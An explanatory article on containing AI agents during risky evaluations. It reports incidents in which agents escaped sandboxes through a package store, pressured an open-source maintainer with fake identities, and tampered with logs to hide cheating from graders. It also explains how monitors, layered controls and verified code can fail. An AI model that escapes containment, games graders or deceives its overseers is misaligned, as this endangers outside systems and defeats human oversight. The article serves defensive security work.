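Both organisations have since become more cautious. Semafor reported in August that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. UK AISI used to grant internet access by default in this kind of exercise and now requires a justification. Schneier calls refusing to test "the stupidest thing to do", but says the companies have to get much better at security.

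Realism is a weak reason to give agents live internet access in containment tests. Testers can put their own server outside the network filter and detect an escape just as well as they could with a stranger's website. Realism matters more when testers want to know how well a model could attack a company, because outside information may help it. A stored copy of relevant web pages could supply much of that information. Testers could compare scores with and without live access in a few closely watched runs to measure how much realism they lose by using the copy.

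Another compromise is to let agents read from the internet but not write to it. For sites on an approved list, METR's network proxy by default accepts only requests to fetch data, so an agent can copy code from GitHub but can't upload any. This would probably have prevented the worst of UK AISI's incident, in which an agent submitted malicious code to a public project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. (The maintainer refused.) METR cautions that an agent can still hide data in the address it requests, and that on some sites a read request can trigger an action. Read access can also spoil a test, as when Kimi K3 found its answers just by reading GitHub.

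### Official guidance

NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the successor to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, co-wrote the US practices, which came out in October 2026. The practices are voluntary and cover both training and evaluation. They advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit flaws frequently, to use infrastructure only once where possible, and to build ways of stopping agents quickly. They also recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them, but using AI for this only if an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems.

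The Australian Signals Directorate followed in November with *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which focuses on tests where agents can run code or use credentials, or where testers have reduced the model's safeguards. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, giving the agent credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. This is compatible with the US agencies' advice to tell agents clearly what is out of scope. Clear instructions may reduce the number of attempts, but the sandbox still has to withstand an agent that ignores them.

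In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI says it will work with industry on practices that could later inform formal standards. It doesn't plan to impose requirements on developers. In August, OpenAI said it would bring together AI institutes, evaluators and other developers to discuss high-risk tests, and Irregular promised a white paper on running them securely.

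The US practices include verifying and strengthening containment before restarting agents. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations too soon in July, and agents were quickly back online. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing its test design, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

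## Which hardening measures work?

The measures with the best evidence take something away from the agent, such as a feature it could attack or a connection it could misuse. Extra layers help a lot if they fail for different reasons, but a shared weak point removes most of that benefit. A monitor prevents harm only if a person or an automated system stops the agent in time. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, can rule out many logic flaws, but it can't show that the specification contains the right rules.

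Most of this evidence comes from single cases. Nobody appears to have added these measures to a sandbox one at a time and counted how many escapes each prevents.

### Removing a kind of flaw

If developers only fix flaws one at a time, an agent can look for the next one. Mozilla took a broader approach with Firefox, whose privileged parent process uses JavaScript. JavaScript objects inherit much of their behaviour from shared templates called prototypes, so altering a prototype can change how every object based on it behaves. In recent years, researchers reported several sandbox escapes to Mozilla that worked by corrupting prototypes in the parent process. Mozilla froze the prototypes by default instead of fixing each flaw individually.

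When AI models later audited the browser, Mozilla's logs showed that they tried many times to escape by this route and that the frozen prototypes blocked them. This is good evidence because the models chose the route themselves and the defence was already in place. But Mozilla doesn't say how many times they tried, and the models found other ways out of the sandboxed process.

The same approach would work on a package store. An operator can load the store with packages in advance and then disconnect it from the internet, so that it can't relay an agent's requests there. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly recommends a disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded beforehand, for especially risky work, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Somebody has to keep the disconnected store up to date by hand, and agents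 might still use it to leave each other messages.

Some measures remove a kind of flaw in one place but make it possible in another. For example, the NCSC suggests a proxy that adds credentials to an agent's requests, so the agent never sees the credentials and can't pass them on. However, the proxy could become a confused deputy unless it checks what each request is for, and that check could have a logic flaw.

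### Shrinking what must be trusted

Every feature an agent can reach adds code that must be correct. Before the third round of its virtual-machine experiment, Trail of Bits rebuilt the virtual machine software with only the features it needed. The agent still found eight flaws in that software and the host's other programs, and combined four of them to escape.

Two of the unused flaws show how hardening can help. One was in code for drawing the screen, which never ran because the virtual machine had no display. The other was in the host's printing service and would have let the agent overwrite files, but AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files a program can touch, blocked access to the files the agent needed. The agent still compromised the host despite these two barriers.

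Operators may not know every component they are trusting. The Trail of Bits researcher had never heard of the networking library whose flaws let the agent escape in the second round. Firecracker avoids much of this problem by leaving features out from the start, although Trail of Bits thinks the agent might have escaped from it with more time.

Cloud providers usually rely on a hypervisor to keep their customers apart, and sometimes on separate physical machines. The NCSC's computing scale for agents covers a similar range, from running alongside other work with no isolation to running on dedicated hardware. Its network scale has four levels, from unrestricted access to no external network. The strictest network level also requires a locally hosted model, because an agent that uses a remote model needs a connection to it, which must also be secured.

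The NCSC published this advice on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC also recommends separating the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the servers that run the model from each other where possible.

Each agent should have its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials that expire as soon as practical. These precautions make a stolen credential less useful and help investigators work out which agent did what. They don't help if a service accepts requests without a credential. In early July, OpenAI stopped giving new runs the shared credential, but within about two days an agent had started another message board using requests that needed no credential.

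### Independent layers

OpenAI concluded from the July incident that every security objective needs several independent controls.

Two layers that each fail in one run in 100 will fail together in only one run in 10,000 if their failures are independent. But if both rely on a service that fails in one run in 200, and its failure opens both layers, they will fail together at least that often, however good the rest of their code is.

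To get the exact rate, let s be the chance that the service fails and q the chance that a layer fails for its own reasons when the service is working. Each layer still fails in one run in 100 overall, so q is 1/199. If those other failures are independent,

P(both fail) = s + (1 − s) × q² = 1/199

In 10,000 runs, that means about 50 escapes, compared with one if the layers were fully independent. The second layer only halves the failure rate of the first. A third layer that relied on the same service would barely help, because the rate can't fall below one in 200. Improving the service would help much more. If it failed in one run in 2,000 and q stayed the same, both layers would fail together in about one run in 1,900.

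OpenAI's package store was a shared service of this kind. The virtual machine and the network filter were separate barriers, but both let the agent contact the store. A shared misunderstanding can have the same effect. If two teams each believe that the other has turned off the internet connection, adding more layers that rely on this belief won't help.

The calculation also assumes that each run starts afresh. If a breach lasts, agents can get past the controls one at a time, although OpenAI argues that they have to get past several independent controls simultaneously. Suppose one agent gets through the first of two layers and leaves it open for later agents. If each layer takes 100 runs on average to breach, the agents need about 200 runs to get through both. They would need about 10,000 if every breach ended with its run.

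Trail of Bits recommends limiting how long agents can run and giving each one a clean environment. The cleaning has to include anything agents can write to, because wiping a container doesn't remove a stolen key or a note an agent saved in a shared service.

### Monitors that lead to a stop

A monitor needs a record that the agent can't change. OpenAI found that the models in the July incident sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the automated grader. None of the log tampering that OpenAI observed affected the records its graders and monitors read, but successful tampering would have been the hardest kind to observe. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) reports that agents in UK AISI's incident the same month edited their earlier activity to make it look harmless after somebody raised the alarm.

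One standard way to protect a log is to chain its entries together. The recorder computes a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

fᵢ = H(entryᵢ, fᵢ₋₁)

A hash-chained log computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint. It uses a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same result. If an agent changes an old entry, that entry's fingerprint and every later one will be wrong. A reviewer can detect this by keeping the latest fingerprint on another machine. But an agent that controls the recorder can write a false entry with a valid fingerprint, so the recorder should run outside the sandbox.

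A monitor should also refuse a command if it can't finish checking it. This stops an agent from getting a command through by keeping the reviewer busy until the time limit passes, but it can also interrupt legitimate work. If the reviewer fails to answer one command in 1,000, a run of 2,000 commands has an 86% chance of at least one failure. Operators would be tempted to turn off a rule that ended so many runs. If the monitor retried each failed check, and the two failures were independent, the rule would interrupt only about 0.2% of runs. If an agent has deliberately overloaded the reviewer, the retry will probably fail too, and the monitor should then pause the agent.

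Reviewing commands before they run can prevent harm that reading a log afterwards can only limit. After UK AISI's incident, NCSC chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse warned that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough", as UKTN (2026) reports. OpenAI offers its customers a system in which a second model reviews any action that needs extra permissions. In preliminary experiments on records of the July incident, this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested, though agents that faced such a system might have behaved differently.

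Monitoring also has to be switched on to work. OpenAI was already monitoring its models' written reasoning in much of its training and internal coding work, but not in the evaluations that led to the incident. Hugging Face first detected the intrusion with AI-assisted monitoring, in which a language model sorted through its security data and several signals together revealed the break-in. The company later used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. People would have taken much longer to read this much activity, but the tools detected the compromise only after it had happened.

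Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule would probably have stopped the run on 27 June, when responders correctly identified what the agents were doing but let them continue. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to reach staff, so an agent could have an hour in total, which is about how long the agent in Trail of Bits' first round took to freeze the host.

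The NCSC suggests that organisations first run experiments during office hours, when more people are available to watch. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends. OpenAI doesn't say whether this affected its response.

The NCSC also says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug", which may take more than stopping the agent's own process. Cutting the connection to the model prevents the agent from issuing new commands, but programs it has already started can keep running. Operators therefore also need a way to cut the sandbox's network access.

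### Continuous audits

OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July. Even a thorough test can go out of date, because several small, seemingly unrelated changes can together open a gap. OpenAI therefore recommends that organisations use their own AI agents to keep attacking their systems and check that the security invariants still hold. Mozilla similarly plans to scan every change to Firefox's code as developers make it.

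Shared blind spots are less of a problem for audits than for layered defenses. If the auditor and the contained agent use the same model, the flaws that are easiest for the agent to find should also be the easiest for the auditor to find. But the auditor needs a comparable amount of compute, because a few audit runs may miss a flaw that thousands of agents would find in a week. The contained model may also be newer and more capable than the one that did the audit.

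Audits help only if somebody fixes the flaws they find. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's repair effort. The NCSC says most organisations should worry more about patching known flaws than about zero-days, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. More than 40,000 vulnerabilities received an official identifier in 2025. A US government catalogue added about 400 that attackers had exploited, and only about 40 of those were zero-days when attackers first used them.

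Trail of Bits' results partly support this advice. In three of its four rounds, the agent relied only on flaws that were already public or repaired. One repair hadn't reached the researcher's computer because nobody had labelled it a security fix, so installing only labelled fixes isn't enough. Trail of Bits now considers fast updates essential.

But the NCSC's figures describe ordinary attackers, who can choose among millions of poorly maintained computers. An agent in a sandbox can attack only what it can reach, so it has a reason to look for new flaws if there are no known ones. OpenAI's agents got online in July through a flaw that JFrog didn't know about, so no update could have fixed it. Patching should come first because it takes little effort, but a team trying to contain capable models also needs to search for unknown flaws.

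An AI agent that audits a sandbox needs to be sandboxed itself, because the search for flaws carries its own risks. The NCSC warns that AI tools for finding vulnerabilities can leak information, and that operators need to think about the tools' permissions and any access they have to live systems.

### What OpenAI did and what it promised

OpenAI's technical report groups its security measures under the heading "Changes made", but several of them were unfinished when it came out in August. The table separates them:

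| Measure | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Remove the package store from the research sandboxes | Done |
| Run high-risk or untrusted model code in virtual machines | Required |
| Put two separate layers of network isolation around that code | In place |
| Monitor reasoning whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations | Required |
| Narrow outbound connections across all research clusters | Under way |
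| Isolate, restrict or replace the remaining supporting services | Under way |
| Test the environments continuously with OpenAI's own models | In development, with first assessments under way |
| Halt evaluations of a given type across the whole company | In development |
| End a run automatically if nobody answers an alert | In development |
| Shut down severe problems without human involvement | Long-term goal |

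Removing the package store was probably the most important measure, because it eliminated the route that agents had used most. The sandbox enforces one layer of network isolation and the surrounding cluster enforces another, which could also help a great deal if the two are independent. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries, as agents did on 19 July.

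Some tasks can still use another supporting service, OpenAI's web cache, which fetches pages for agents. In May, agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face with other people's exposed credentials and to set up a relay to other websites. High-risk tasks can now use only a cached service, and OpenAI approves live fetching for other tasks case by case. These limits reduce the risk, but containment still depends on the cache's own code enforcing them.

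Most of the unfinished measures are for stopping agents and testing the controls. As of August, OpenAI's response to a severe alert still relied on a person making the right decision. The company had also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its safeguards worked.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A test shows how a program behaves on particular inputs, while a proof can cover every possible input. In formal verification, people write a specification S in mathematical language and prove a statement of this form about the program P:

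for every input x, if the assumptions A hold, then P's behaviour on x satisfies S

A computer checks every step of the proof, so it catches gaps even where the reasoning looks convincing. The proof relies on assumptions, such as the processor working as its manual describes.

This can catch a logic flaw like the one in the file server that sends confidential files when its database is busy. Suppose the specification says the server sends a file only to an agent on that file's permitted list. The proof has to cover each answer the database might give. If the answer is "denied", the server sends nothing, so the rule holds. If the answer is "allowed", the rule holds, assuming the database is correct. If the answer is an error, the server sends the file, but nothing implies that the agent has permission. The proof can't be completed, and the step where it fails points to the flaw.

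Suppose the specification requires only that the server never send a file after the database has answered "denied". The faulty server follows this rule, so the proof is valid, but the server still gives confidential files to unauthorized agents. Like the programmer, the person who wrote the specification forgot that the database might not answer.

The best-known verified system is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009, researchers completed a machine-checked proof that its code, fewer than 10,000 lines, meets its specification. Anderson's panel had wanted a security mechanism small enough to analyse completely, and the seL4 project showed that this was possible for a working kernel.

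Amazon has since applied the method to a commercial cloud service. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component of Amazon's hypervisor that controls all access to the virtual machines' memory, processor state and devices. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through this component, so only a small amount of code needs a proof. Amazon uses it on its servers with Graviton5 processors.

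The main security property concerns confidentiality. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, calls it a noninterference-style property. Leaving aside information that a virtual machine is allowed to release, the general idea is this:

if s ~ t, then step(s) ~ step(t)

Here s and t are two possible states of the whole computer, and s ~ t means that an observer can't tell them apart. For example, they might differ only in a secret held by another virtual machine. If every step preserves the relation, the observer can never learn the secret from the behaviour that the proof models. A separate proof shows that operations on one virtual machine don't affect another's private state.

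The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), later put the figure at 330,000 and claimed "no logical errors in isolation enforcement". The claim applies only to what the specification states and the code the proofs cover. According to Saidi, the proofs cover the operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and Amazon plans to extend them to the engine's other security-relevant parts. The proofs also assume that the hardware and the compiler are correct.

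A proof's assumption that the hardware works correctly could matter for a sandbox. In Trail of Bits' third round, the agent tried to read the host's memory through processor flaws that the researcher had not protected against. The method proved too unreliable, but a proof that assumes a perfect processor would not have ruled it out.

All of this evidence comes from Amazon. The company plans to let outside reviewers inspect the source code and proofs, which would allow them to judge whether the specification forbids the right things.

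Amazon's proof addresses one of the hardest parts of containment, but it wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's incident, because the agents' first route to the internet went through a service they were allowed to use. Even virtual machines that are perfectly isolated from each other can exchange messages through a package store that both can write to.

### Bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems that came with machine-checked proofs. Each system kept copies of data on several machines and had to keep the copies consistent. The researchers read the code, wrote tests and fed the systems faulty network traffic and disk errors. They found 16 bugs:

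| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The layer connecting verified code to the network and disk | 11 | The server could mistake one request for several commands |
| The specification | 2 | The rule that each request takes effect only once was missing |
| The verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make a tool accept an incorrect program |
| The verified protocols | 0 | None |

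The last row is strong evidence that verification works where people apply it. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, which are hard to get right. Mature systems without proofs had many such bugs. In the verified systems, the remaining bugs were at the edges of the verified code, in parts that were usually only a few hundred lines long.

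One of these bugs resembles the flaw in the invented file server. After a crash, a server tried to open a file containing its saved data. If that failed for any reason, the server treated the file as missing and continued without it. A temporary error could therefore make the server return results as if earlier operations had never happened. Another bug crashed a server when verified code ran out of memory, a case the proof didn't cover.

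The missing rule in the table shows how a program can have a logic flaw despite a valid proof. One system made sure that a repeated request took effect only once, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues turned the protection off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The system's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider the rule part of the guarantee they were proving. Users who expected the usual guarantee could still have wrongly assumed that the proof covered it.

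This experiment suggests that developers can test a specification by deliberately breaking a security check and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require that check. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes such changes automatically, and other tools that test the connecting layer. Together, the tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

The study is small, and the systems were research prototypes. But the pattern is relevant to sandboxes, which also have a core surrounded by code that handles networks, files and errors. The system with the least unverified code had no bugs in its connecting layer, which is another reason to keep that layer small.

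### Who writes the specification?

Proving software correct used to take experts years, so few teams could consider it. AI agents can now write large computer-checked proofs in days or weeks, but they still need a specification of what the software should do.

If an AI can prove in a week that software does what it should, deciding what the software should and shouldn't do may become the slowest part of the work. Mathematicians usually agree on what to prove before they start, and Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state. Nobody has an equivalent statement for a typical package store, which has to handle many kinds of package, user and request.

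Models can help draft a specification, but they need information about what the operator wants. A model that sees only the faulty file server's code might copy the code's mistake into the specification. It might instead guess that confidential files need a stricter rule, as Mythos Preview did with login functions. Somebody who knows which files are confidential still has to check the draft.

A proof could establish that no command runs without a verdict from the monitor and that the log records every verdict. It couldn't establish that the verdicts are right, for the same reason that a fuzzer can't check them.

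The best candidates for verification are small programs with short rules, such as a network filter or a file server. A full package store would be a poor candidate, but many sandboxes don't need one. An operator could replace it with a program that only serves a fixed list of approved files, has no internet connection and accepts no uploads. Its specification might fit on a page, and it would remove most of the routes that OpenAI's agents used through the store.
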